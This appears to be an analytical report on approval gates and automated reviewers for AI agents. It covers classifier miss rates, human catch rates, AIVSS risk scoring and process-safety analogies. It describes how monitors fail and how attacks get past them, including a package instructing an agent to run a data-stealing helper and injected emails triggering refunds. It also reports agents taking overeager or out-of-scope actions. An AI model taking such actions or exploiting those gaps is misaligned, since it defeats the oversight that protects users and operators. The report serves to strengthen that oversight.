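An approval gate that covers only irreversible actions might rarely interrupt people. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, 0.8% of the 998,481 tool calls sampled were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 10,000 calls would trigger 80 prompts.

The retailer should expect a larger share of irreversible actions than the sample showed, because nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, and much of that work is easy to undo. The office agent routinely emails customers, which is Anthropic's example of an irreversible action. A Claude model classified the calls, and it couldn't always distinguish real actions from simulated ones.

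The study also examined how Claude Code users supervise the calls they don't approve individually. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. It argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

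The figures fit that account, but they don't show that watching catches harm. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting an agent also can't undo an email it has already sent. Watching therefore suits calls in the lower tiers, where there is time to undo a mistake.

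People who supervise an agent still need to know when to check its work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) models this as a problem of saving time. In its first study, with eight participants, people usually checked the final result, searched the agent's steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. More frequent checks take more time, but they shorten the search and leave less to redo.

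If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the chance that the first error comes at step *m* after the last check is

*p*ᵐ⁻¹ × (1 − *p*)

For each possible position of the next check, the model adds up the time to confirm the result and the expected time to find and correct an error and redo the work. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest total time. In a five-step example where all these times were equal, the steps had success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Once the user had verified the first step, the model scheduled checks after the second, third and fifth. It skipped a check after the fourth because the later steps were more reliable and little work remained.

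Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the schedule cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred it. Almost all the benefit came in tasks where the error occurred early, which took about 29% less time. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower.

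The study didn't compare the schedule with approval of every step, and its model accounts only for time. The model also assumes that a person who checks can tell whether the result is right, and that the agent can redo any mistakes. Those assumptions are reasonable for a shopping cart but not for a refund to a stranger. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. A retailer could combine scheduled and mandatory checks by basing the schedule for drafts and file edits on the agent's error rate, and requiring approval for every refund because of what a mistake would cost.

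### Automated reviewers ahead of the person

Every method of reducing approval prompts in the products that Wang and colleagues surveyed had a security drawback. Allow rules let the agent do more without asking, and sandboxes worked only if someone had configured them properly. An automated reviewer can also reduce the number of approvals people must handle. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

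Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and a slower check reasons through whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. The second stage reduced that to 0.4%, but in a separate set of 52 real overeager actions, it raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting a shared history.

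The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. This prevents the agent's arguments, or an attacker's text in a tool output, from influencing its decisions. But without the outputs, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. Codex's Auto-review does receive tool outputs and can run its own read-only checks, which gives it more context but exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

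Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The other 720 would have required a person's approval in manual mode, but the automated reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so there were three prompts instead of 720.

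Both products have a fallback for repeated denials. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session, and if no person is present, it ends the run. According to OpenAI, Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one exact action for a retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

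These fallbacks bring in a person when the reviewer keeps denying the agent's calls. That person can overturn a correct denial but can't stop a harmful call that the reviewer allows, because allowed calls don't trigger a prompt. To add protection, the person has to see some of the calls that the reviewer would have allowed.

Willison objects that even on Anthropic's figures, auto mode misses 11% of dangerous commands. The testers missed 86%, so an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode before the total harm was greater. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete only about 25% more code changes. But an attacker can deliberately choose commands that auto mode is likely to miss. Willison describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a helper program that secretly steals data. He doubts that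 any version of auto mode could stop this, and he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

Independent tests on ambiguous requests support the objection more strongly. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reused the 128 requests from Ji and colleagues on newer versions of three products. The automated reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They blocked authorised actions about as often as unauthorised ones, with no statistically significant difference. The reviewers were also inconsistent. In three rounds on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16.

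### What a person adds to a classifier

If a classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands and a human reviewer misses 86.4%, the two in sequence should miss about 9.5%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. Anthropic's experiment provides a way to check this, because the company ran its classifier on the same commands that the 1,053 testers saw. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction.

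| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937) but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If the two sets of mistakes were independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. A shortfall that large would rarely happen by chance, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too. Adding the testers raised the number of blocked commands from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%).

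These numbers make it hard to justify asking a person about everything the classifier allows, but the testers did not know the code. In the ambiguous requests that Yang and colleagues studied, by contrast, the user knows which jobs are theirs even if the request doesn't say so. A user who reads the prompt could therefore catch errors that the classifier cannot. The 5% probably understates what someone with that knowledge would add, especially on a short list of important calls.

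Some of Anthropic's customers already divide the work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each call by hand when an agent works on live systems. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. At the self-driving company Nuro, engineers block commands such as mass deletion outright, and one reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. These customers like automated review but still keep a top tier of actions for themselves, though the interviews are success stories chosen by the vendor and don't show that the arrangement reduces harm.

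The retailer could do the same with its decision table. A classifier would check the order confirmations that an employee now approves, and the clerk would still approve every refund. If the classifier also checked the refunds, the clerk should decide before seeing its result, because a busy clerk might stop reading after seeing that the classifier had approved the refund.

### Correcting the tiers

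The gate records which calls people refused and why. If the clerk refuses one refund in 20 because the order number belongs to another customer, the refund tool's tier is probably right and the agent needs a better way to look up orders. If an employee has approved 2,000 order confirmations and a later check finds nothing wrong, the retailer might move confirmations to a lower tier. An incident involving a call that never needed approval suggests that the call's tier is too low.

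Anthropic built its set of 52 overeager actions for testing auto mode from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. OpenAI suggests examining past Auto-review sessions before changing permissions. If too many routine actions need review, it recommends making narrow changes to the sandbox or the rules rather than teaching the reviewer to approve those actions.

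Approvals are weaker evidence than refusals about which tier a call belongs in. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that software could learn the thresholds between tiers from the user's behaviour, so that someone who always approves web searches would no longer get prompts for them. This is harmless for web searches, but a tired clerk also approves nearly everything, and software that learned from the clerk would remove the gate where it was working worst. A call should move down a tier only after somebody has checked a sample of the approved calls and found them harmless. The reason for moving it should be that it can do little harm, not that people review it well, because the move would remove that review.

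Refusals also can't reveal dangerous calls in a tier that nobody reviews. The retailer would have to look for them, perhaps by reading 20 randomly chosen low-risk calls each week. If one low-risk call in 100 were harmful, a sample of 20 would include at least one about 18% of the time, so finding the first would usually take several weeks. Incident reports would reveal some of the others, but only after an incident had happened.

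People may also disagree about what a refusal means. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real people might differ less, but the retailer should still record the reason for each refusal so that one cautious clerk doesn't set the tier for everyone.

A recorded reason can become a rule for both the agent and its reviewers. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions in their tests broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' outputs. They then added a statement of scope to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain person and project. The automated reviewers had wrongly approved between 67% and 92% of those 132 actions, and with the added statement they wrongly approved between 8%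 and 26%. They also blocked fewer authorised actions.

The statements came from the same rules that Yang and colleagues used to mark the answers, so a retailer's first attempt at writing such statements would probably help less. The statements also changed what the agents tried to do. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the statements, none of the 384 runs produced an out-of-scope action for a reviewer to catch.

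## How risk scores count human approval

The retailer may want a risk score as well as a tier, perhaps because an insurer asks for one or the administrator has to rank a list of flaws. A clerk's approval can be counted at several points in calculating the score. Depending on which point is used, a flaw can stay in the most urgent band or drop to the middle of the list.

AIVSS, a scoring system for security flaws in AI agents, shows how this happens. Its publisher is OWASP, a non-profit foundation that offers free guidance on software security. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Spektion (2026), a security vendor, reported that it was still the current version in mid-2026, and no newer version appears to have come out by early December.

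### The AIVSS formulas

A rater starts with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which grades the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. OWASP's reasoning is that the same flaw can do more damage in an agent. A flaw that exposes a database is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with that flaw could read the records, interpret them and email them to a competitor. The rater therefore adds an uplift called the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

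AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The first bracketed term is the gap between the CVSS score and 10. The factor sum determines how much of that gap the agent's features fill. The rater gives each of ten features a value of 0, 0.5 or 1. The features include the agent's autonomy, the reach of its tools, its memory between sessions and its ability to change its own code.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated a working attack, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. The default is 0.97, because an attack on an agent is often ordinary text that needs little further engineering.

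The final score then allows for safeguards:

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The rater rounds the result to one decimal place and assigns it a band: Low (up to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) or Critical (9.0 and above). NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, uses the same bands for CVSS scores.

Unlike a risk tier, which labels a tool, these formulas score a flaw. The retailer could score the agent's tendency to follow instructions in strangers' emails, and the refund tool would affect the score because it changes what an attacker can gain.

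The score also doesn't measure exposure. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains CVSS, warns that the base score measures severity rather than risk. AIVSS's threat multiplier adds some information about likelihood, but no entry records how many refunds the agent issues in a month.

### Autonomy and mitigation

Human approval can change two of the AIVSS entries. The autonomy factor is 0 when a human is always in the loop, 0.5 when the agent acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed work, and 1 when it acts alone in live systems. The mitigation factor is 1.00 when safeguards are absent or ineffective, 0.83 when they are partial, and 0.67 when they are strong.

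In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an agent that anyone on the internet can reach. The agent has tools for generating code and uses them to infect the company's internal systems. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4, and the agent has a factor sum of 9.0, including the full 1.0 for autonomy. With the default threat multiplier and no mitigation,

AARS = (10 − 9.4) × 0.90 × 0.97 ≈ 0.52

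AIVSS = (9.4 + 0.52) × 1.00 ≈ 9.9

Suppose the company now requires a person to approve everything the agent does. The new score depends on where the rater enters the approval.

| How the rater counts approval | Calculation | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | (9.4 + 0.52) × 1.00 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Autonomy of 0 | (9.4 + 0.47) × 1.00 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Partial mitigation | (9.4 + 0.52) × 0.83 | 8.2 | High |
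| Strong mitigation | (9.4 + 0.52) × 0.67 | 6.6 | Medium |

Autonomy makes so little difference because it is one of ten factors that equally share the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10. Here that gap is 0.6 points, so removing all the agent's autonomy lowers the score by about 0.06, which is lost in rounding. The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, so even partial mitigation lowers it by 1.7 points, about 29 times as much.

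The mitigation factor can lower a flaw's score below its CVSS score, although OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor for the risk, to which the agent's features can only add. With strong mitigation, the tool-misuse flaw scores almost three points less than it would as an ordinary software flaw with no agent involved.

The autonomy factor can also give a better score to an agent that asks about everything. An agent that searches mail freely but needs approval for refunds would get 0.5, while one that needs approval for every call would get 0, even if the clerk were worn out by all the prompts. Because AARS is specific to each flaw, a rater can avoid this by judging autonomy only for the actions that flaw involves. For an injected refund, the rater would look at whether the refund waits for the clerk's approval.

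### User interaction in CVSS

A rater might record approval under CVSS's user-interaction metric, so the score may already include some credit for it before the AIVSS calculation begins. The metric records whether an attack needs anyone besides the attacker to take part. CERT/CC's *User Interaction*, a reference page from a US computer-security centre, lists three values. "None" means the attacker needs nobody else. "Passive" means the victim takes part involuntarily, for instance by visiting a web page that somebody has tampered with. "Active" means the victim has to take a specific, conscious step. "None" gives the highest severity score.

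An approval gate seems to count as "Active". FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) gives accepting a prompt or security warning as an example. An attacker who plants a refund instruction in an email needs the clerk to press "approve".

But FIRST designed the metric to measure how far an attack depends on participation by someone other than the attacker. The rater treats the click as a step in the attack and does not consider how likely the person is to refuse. The value would be the same for a clerk who refuses nine in ten harmful refunds as for one who refuses none. The metric also requires an attacker, so it doesn't fit an agent that sends Ms Okafor's refund to the wrong customer by mistake.

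CVSS also describes a flaw separately from the defences around it. The base score describes the flaw in a reasonable worst case. An organisation records any defences it has added in the environmental metrics, which include a modified version of the user interaction metric.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes a control much like an approval gate. When an unlisted program tries to run, the user has to justify it and an administrator approves or denies the request. In the guide's running example, the score drops from 9.3 to 5.4 after user interaction is raised to "Active" and changes are made for network access, attack complexity and privileges. The guide recommends validating a control before adjusting a score for it.

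AIVSS takes the base score as its input, so a gate the retailer has added should not affect that number. However, OWASP's examples apply the user interaction metric loosely. The tool-misuse example uses "Active", although the scenario mentions no person except the attacker. In another example, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goals, and OWASP chooses "Active" because the attacker has to hold a dialogue with the assistant. The CVSS definition of user interaction excludes the attacker, so "None" seems to fit both scenarios better. Using "None" would raise the base score for tool misuse to 10.0, leaving no room for any of the ten agent factors to increase it.

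### Counting one approval twice

If a rater sets autonomy to zero because of the clerk's approval and also enters that approval as a mitigation, the same safeguard lowers the score twice. OWASP's scoring instructions do not rule this out. The table applies this double counting to four of the worked examples, with approval as a partial mitigation.

| Example | CVSS | No credit | Autonomy of 0 | Partial mitigation | Both |
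|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| False data fed to a water-treatment agent | 6.9 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Poisoned memory in a publicity agent | 5.8 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Gradual change of an assistant's goals | 2.1 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

Double counting lowers the score by at most 0.4 points in these examples. That is enough to move a score near the edge of a band into the band below, and it leaves the poisoned-memory flaw only just inside High. If the rater has also counted the approval as user interaction in the CVSS score, the same approval has lowered the result three times.

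Autonomy describes what the agent can do alone, while mitigation describes how well the safeguards work. That difference is a good reason to use both entries when the mitigation is something other than approval, such as a sandbox or a cap on payments. But when the clerk is the only safeguard, both entries depend on the same person reading the same prompt. The retailer should therefore count each safeguard in only one entry. Approval fits best under mitigation, where the rater has to consider whether it works.

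Even a correctly calculated reduction is easy to misread. OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0, so raters should not average scores. They should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal, because both are Critical, but 6.8 and 7.2 as different, because they fall in different bands.

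A drop from 9.9 to 6.6 therefore doesn't mean that approval has removed a third of the risk. The formula is hard to reconcile with this warning, because it multiplies the score by 0.67 as if a third of the score were a meaningful quantity. Multiplying by a fraction makes sense for expected losses in dollars, because a loss of $1,000 is twice as large as a loss of $500.

The 0.67 is also a judgment rather than a measurement. OWASP calls it a provisional value that the designers agreed on, to be calibrated once organisations report how well their safeguards work. Until then, strong mitigation lowers even a 10.0 to 6.7, so the flaw cannot rate higher than Medium. With partial mitigation, the maximum is 8.3, so no flaw can rate Critical.

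### Scoring the settings or the results

Raters also need evidence that a gate deserves credit, and one source is the agent's configuration. *Human Approval for High-Risk Actions (Claude Managed Agent)*, an automated check from the AI evaluation company LatticeFlow, reads the permission setting of each of an agent's tools. The agent gets a 1 if every enabled tool requires approval, apart from those the operator has whitelisted, and a 0 otherwise.

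In the passing example, the operator has whitelisted three tools for reading and searching files. Shell commands, file edits and file writes need approval, and fetching web pages is switched off. The failing example is similar, except that the edit tool runs without approval.

This check is easy to repeat, and it covers tools from connected MCP servers. Every enabled tool must either require approval or be on the whitelist, so if a server added one that met neither condition, the score would fall to 0 at the next check. But the operator of the failing agent could also raise the score to 1 by whitelisting the edit tool, and the agent would go on editing files as before.

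The approver's behaviour has no effect on this score. The check measures part of the coverage term in the exposure formula and none of the catch rate. Experiments have found catch rates from about 14% to about 76%, so two agents with identical settings could both score 1 and leave very different amounts of exposure. A score based on measured behaviour would instead use results such as the share of planted refunds that the clerk refuses.

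AIVSS mixes the two approaches. The autonomy factor can be 0 based on the settings alone, even if the human in the loop approves everything. The mitigation factor is stricter. A safeguard counts as strong only if it is effective, validated and consistently enforceable under real conditions and, where applicable, blocks the action when something breaks. A safeguard that nobody has tested against realistic misuse counts as partial at best, so passing a check like LatticeFlow's could justify a mitigation factor of 0.83 but not 0.67.

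OWASP does not specify what catch rate makes an approval gate effective. If the clerk refuses three of 20 planted refunds, one rater might call the gate ineffective and use 1.00, while another might call it partial and use 0.83. The first would then rate a flaw that scores 8.0 without safeguards as High, and the second would rate it as Medium.

### When the score decides who must approve

OWASP recommends that a committee use AIVSS scores, along with its own judgment, to class each agent as high, moderate or low risk, which helps determine whether the agent needs human-in-the-loop safeguards. The guidance doesn't specify whether the committee should use the score before or after mitigation, but the reported score already includes the mitigation factor. Safeguards already in place, such as human approval, can therefore lower the score used to decide whether the agent needs them.

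Suppose the retailer requires a clerk's approval wherever a flaw scores 7.0 or more. A flaw that lets an injected email trigger a refund scores 8.0 with no safeguards, so the administrator adds a gate. At the next review, the rater counts the gate as partial mitigation, and the score becomes 8.0 × 0.83 ≈ 6.6. This is below the threshold, so the rule no longer requires a gate on the refund tool. If the administrator removes the gate, the score returns to 8.0.

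| Review | Gate in place at the time | Score | Decision under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | No | 8.0 | Add the gate |
| April | Yes | 6.6 | Remove the gate |
| July | No | 8.0 | Add the gate |
| October | Yes | 6.6 | Remove the gate |

The rule has no stable outcome, and the agent issues refunds without approval for half the year. If nobody rated the flaw again after April, the result would be worse, because the retailer's records would still show a Medium score of 6.6 that depends on an approval gate the retailer no longer has.

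OWASP calls for a new assessment at scheduled reviews, such as quarterly or annual ones, and after material changes to a system. Its examples of material changes are additions, such as new agents, tools and models. A rater who relies on these examples might not realise that removing an approval step also changes the risk.

The loop affects inherent scores from 7.0 to about 8.3 with partial credit, and every score from 7.0 up with strong credit, since even a 10.0 falls to 6.7. Strong credit requires validation, so a retailer that had carefully tested its clerk and found the reviews effective would be certain to remove the gate. The autonomy factor can also start the loop. In the example where an assistant's goals gradually change, setting autonomy to 0 lowers the score from 7.1 to 6.7 without any mitigation credit.

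An administrator who did all the rating would probably notice the circular reasoning in removing an approval gate because it works. This is easier to miss when one person rates the flaws and another sets the permissions, or when software applies the threshold automatically.

Using two thresholds would only partly help. The retailer could add a gate at 7.0 and remove it only when the score falls below 5.0, so the refund gate would stay at a score of 6.6. But strong mitigation lowers an inherent score of 7.2 to 4.8, which would remove the gate and restart the loop.

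### Separate scores for the gate and the remaining risk

The retailer can avoid the loop by basing its decision about the gate on the inherent score, worked out as if nobody approved refunds. To do this, it sets the mitigation factor to 1.00, gives autonomy the value it would have without the clerk, and takes no credit for the clerk under user interaction. The score is then 8.0 whether or not the gate is in place, so every review leads to the same decision.

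The residual score of 6.6 then goes in a separate column. The administrator can use it to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable or whether the refund tool needs another safeguard, such as a lower cap. If a test shows that the clerk misses nearly every planted refund, the residual score returns to 8.0. The gate stays, and the retailer knows it has to improve the prompts or find a better safeguard.

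The labels that FIRST uses for CVSS are a useful model. A score marked CVSS-B uses only the base metrics, while CVSS-BE also counts the environmental ones, including an organisation's own defences. The label should appear wherever the score does. Anyone who publishes a CVSS score must also publish the string of values used to calculate it.

AIVSS has no such labels, and recording the mitigation factor is optional. If the retailer's list shows only a score of 6.6, the flaw could be a moderate one with no safeguard, or an 8.0 whose score was lowered because one clerk, who will sometimes be away, has to approve the action.

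The payment system's 500-dollar cap on refunds is a harder case. The cap stays in place whatever the retailer decides about approval, so the retailer could count it in the score that sets the gate without creating a loop. Counting it might also spare the clerk some approval prompts. But the retailer would then have to revise the score whenever the cap changed, which isn't necessary with Rater A's tiers.

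The retailer can still remove the gate if the underlying risk falls. For example, if it limited the refund tool to store credit on existing orders, an attacker would have less to gain. The inherent score might then drop below 7.0, and the clerk could stop approving refunds without the score going back up.

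## Should approval lower a tool's risk score?

Keeping separate inherent and residual scores stops the retailer from removing an approval gate just because the gate has lowered the risk. The retailer still has to decide how far the residual score should fall below the inherent one, and whether a clerk's approval should lower any score at all.

### The case for credit

An approval gate is worth putting on irreversible calls because it lets a person stop the harm before it happens. How much the gate should lower a tool's risk score depends on how often people actually refuse harmful calls. The testers in Anthropic's experiment let 86% of the planted commands through.

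A score that ignores safeguards also hides differences in actual exposure. Suppose two shops use the same refund tool, each with an inherent exposure of 5,000 dollars a month, and only one employs a clerk, who prevents 45% of the expected losses. That shop's exposure falls to 2,750 dollars a month, but the tool scores 8.0 in both shops. An insurer that set premiums by that score would give neither shop a reason to pay for a clerk.

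This is a good argument for reporting a residual score next to the inherent one, but a weaker argument for crediting every gate, because people tend to earn a reward in the easiest way available. If switching a tool to "ask" lowers the score, a shop can do that and let anybody click through the prompts. Tying the credit to how many harmful refunds the clerk refuses would also give the shop a reason to improve the prompts.

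### The argument from user intent

A person may also know something that no software does. Wang and colleagues argue that the central problem in agent security is judging whether an action matches what the user intended, and they give five reasons why people have to take part:

- Requests are vague. "Fix this bug" doesn't say which files the agent may change.
- Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so even a perfect model could not supply it.
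- A model that checks another model can fall for the same injected text.
- A person who states a limit directly saves the software from having to guess it.
- Companies rely on people in practice, and none of the 21 products in the survey had adopted the automated alternative of checking each action against the user's request.

The first two reasons are persuasive, as the ambiguous request to cancel "my stale job" shows. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which letting agents ask users for clarification raised task success by up to 74%. But answering a clarifying question is easier than judging a finished call, because the agent asks for the fact it is missing. When the agent only asks for permission, the user has to notice the mistake.

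The point about direct statements supports written rules more than approval. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets the agent read one project folder. Software can check that rule on every file access without guesswork. Approving a shell command is a much less clear statement, because the person may not know what the command will do.

The popularity of approval prompts proves little about whether they work, since companies may use them because they are easy to build. Wang and colleagues, who do not claim that today's prompts work well, write that approval turns users into "OK-button machines" and that one request to restructure a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts.

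The argument also assumes that the approver is the user. At the retailer, the employee who wrote the request knows that Ms Okafor's lamp arrived broken, while the clerk who approves the refund knows only what is in the order record. The clerk doesn't know what the employee meant, but can still catch a wrong amount or a mismatched order number by checking the facts.

So knowing the user's intent makes a high catch rate possible for some calls, such as the employee's own emails, but someone still has to measure the actual rate.

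### Objections to credit

Approval can lower an estimate of likelihood, but it should not lower a rating that measures only severity, such as Rater A's tiers, because it leaves the worst case unchanged. An injected refund of 3,000 dollars costs the shop 3,000 dollars whether the clerk misses one such refund in ten or nine in ten. Halving the probability of that loss still halves the shop's exposure. For a loss that would bankrupt the shop, however, even a large cut in likelihood may not be enough.

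Another objection is that the catch rate depends on the approver's screen, workload and skill, so it isn't a property of the tool. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the catch rate rose from 45% to about 76% when only the screen changed. Mitchell and colleagues point out that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but don't address whether they realistically can at each decision. A software vendor doesn't know who will approve its refund tool's actions or how many prompts they will face, so it has no basis for lowering the tool's score because customers can switch on approval. The retailer does know, and can reasonably count its clerk's approval when scoring its own installation.

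Critics can also object that an approval setting doesn't show that the clerk reviews refunds, but the retailer can answer with results from planted refunds. The setting is still worth checking, because if the refund tool runs without approval, the clerk's skill can't justify a lower risk score.

Lowering the score for approval might also encourage the retailer to give the agent stronger tools. Suppose the retailer accepts 1,000 dollars of residual exposure a month and believes that the clerk cuts losses tenfold. It could then allow refunds with an inherent exposure of 10,000 dollars. If the clerk actually catches 13.6% of the losses, the residual exposure is 8,640 dollars, more than the 5,000 dollars that the original tool would have cost without a clerk.

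Safeguards exist partly so that people can do more. If a clerk's approval really cut losses tenfold, the shop would be right to let the agent handle larger refunds. The damage in this example comes from overestimating how much the clerk prevents. How often organisations make that mistake with agents is unknown, but the example shows why lowering a risk score for approval without evidence can be worse than not lowering it.

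The last objection is that approval can shift blame to the clerk. When a bad refund goes through, the log shows that the clerk approved it, but the shop loses as much money as it would have without an approver. Managers who can blame the clerk may feel less need to fix the prompt. Mitchell and colleagues observe that industry guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to audit, review and double-check, but users have almost no means of doing so.

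Recording the approver's name helps the shop trace what went wrong, and being responsible may make the clerk more careful. If so, the clerk will refuse more harmful refunds, and the catch rate will already include those refusals. Lowering the risk score further because there is a name in the log would count the same benefit twice.

### How process safety credits an operator

Chemical engineers faced a similar question long before AI agents existed. When a tank is about to overflow, an alarm sounds and an operator may close a valve in time. The engineers have to decide how much safer that makes the plant. Many use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates the likelihood of an accident to the nearest power of ten. The analyst starts with how often something goes wrong, then multiplies by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed.

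HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, gives 1 in 10 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, with regular monitoring, may reduce this to 1 in 100, but no lower. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the probability of failure, so a typical operator has a factor of 10, meaning that ten potential accidents are reduced to one.

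According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a plant that claims a factor larger than 10 has to treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system, to which a separate engineering standard applies. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies gave alarms no credit, while others allowed a factor of up to 100.

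Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, explain why analysts usually stop at 10. Bridges and Clark would expect operators to fail about 5% of the time in a plant that got everything right, from its procedures to its staffing, and analysts normally round that up to 10%. Few plants, if any, come close. Fatigue can multiply the error rate by up to 20, a badly managed workload by up to 10, and a poor display by 10 or more.

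Bridges and Clark prefer that a plant test its operators. They reject some organisations' belief that a written procedure and a training programme are enough to claim the factor of 10. In their example, 20 operators each practise 130 alarm responses once a year. At ten minutes each, the 2,600 tests take about 430 hours in total, or roughly 1% of the operators' working time. Testing a clerk would take much less time, since a planted refund takes about half a minute to answer.

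According to *Using Alarms As a Layer of Protection* (2012), a valid layer of protection is specific, auditable, independent and dependable. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives more detailed conditions, most of which have a counterpart at the retailer.

| Condition for crediting an operator | Counterpart for the refund gate |
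|---|---|
| The operator did not cause the problem | The employee who wrote the request does not approve the refund |
| A written guide explains the response | The clerk has written grounds for refusing, such as a mismatched order number |
| The operator has enough time to respond | The queue is short enough for the clerk to look up each order |
| Drills show that the response works | The retailer keeps the results of planted refunds |
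| Somebody audits the drills and records, typically after one year and then every five | Somebody other than the clerk checks the test results |

A small firm may struggle most with independence. Bridges and Clark normally don't count anyone in the workgroup of the person who made the mistake as independent, including supervisors, because colleagues quickly come to trust one another, so a firm with six staff might have nobody who qualifies.

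Bridges and colleagues let experts accept the factor of 10 without further tests or calculation in simple cases. The operator must have at least 15 minutes, follow explicit instructions, work alone and be able to see whether the response worked. A refund clerk would usually not meet the last condition. The clerk may not hear about a bad refund they approved until a customer complains, and may never learn whether a refund they refused was really bad.

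### Converting catch rates into factors

The same arithmetic applies to an approval gate. If the gate covers every harmful call and the approver catches a share *r* of them, a share 1 − *r* gets through, so

risk reduction factor = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

| Catch rate | Where the figure comes from | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 1.05 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers overall | 1.2 |
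| 45% | Hossain and colleagues, short description | 1.8 |
| About 60% | Yan, approval of each action | 2.5 |
| 75.8% | Hossain and colleagues, consequence statement | 4.1 |
| 90% | HSE, typical operator | 10 |
| 99% | HSE, best operator | 100 |

None of these experiments found a catch rate close to the 90% that a factor of 10 requires. Bridges and Clark round failure rates up to the next power of ten, which would turn even the consequence statement's 24% failure rate into 100% and give it no credit. That is too strict for a retailer, which would benefit from cutting its refund losses by about three-quarters. Still, the approval prompts in these experiments fall far short of what process engineers normally count as a safeguard.

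The factor also depends on coverage, the share *c* of harmful calls on which the gate fires, and equals 1 ÷ (1 − *c* × *r*). If coverage is 75%, as it might be in Claude Code, even a perfect approver would achieve a factor of only 4. Gating more of the harmful calls may take less effort than training the approver.

These factors apply to expected losses, not to AIVSS scores.

### Where the comparison with alarms fails

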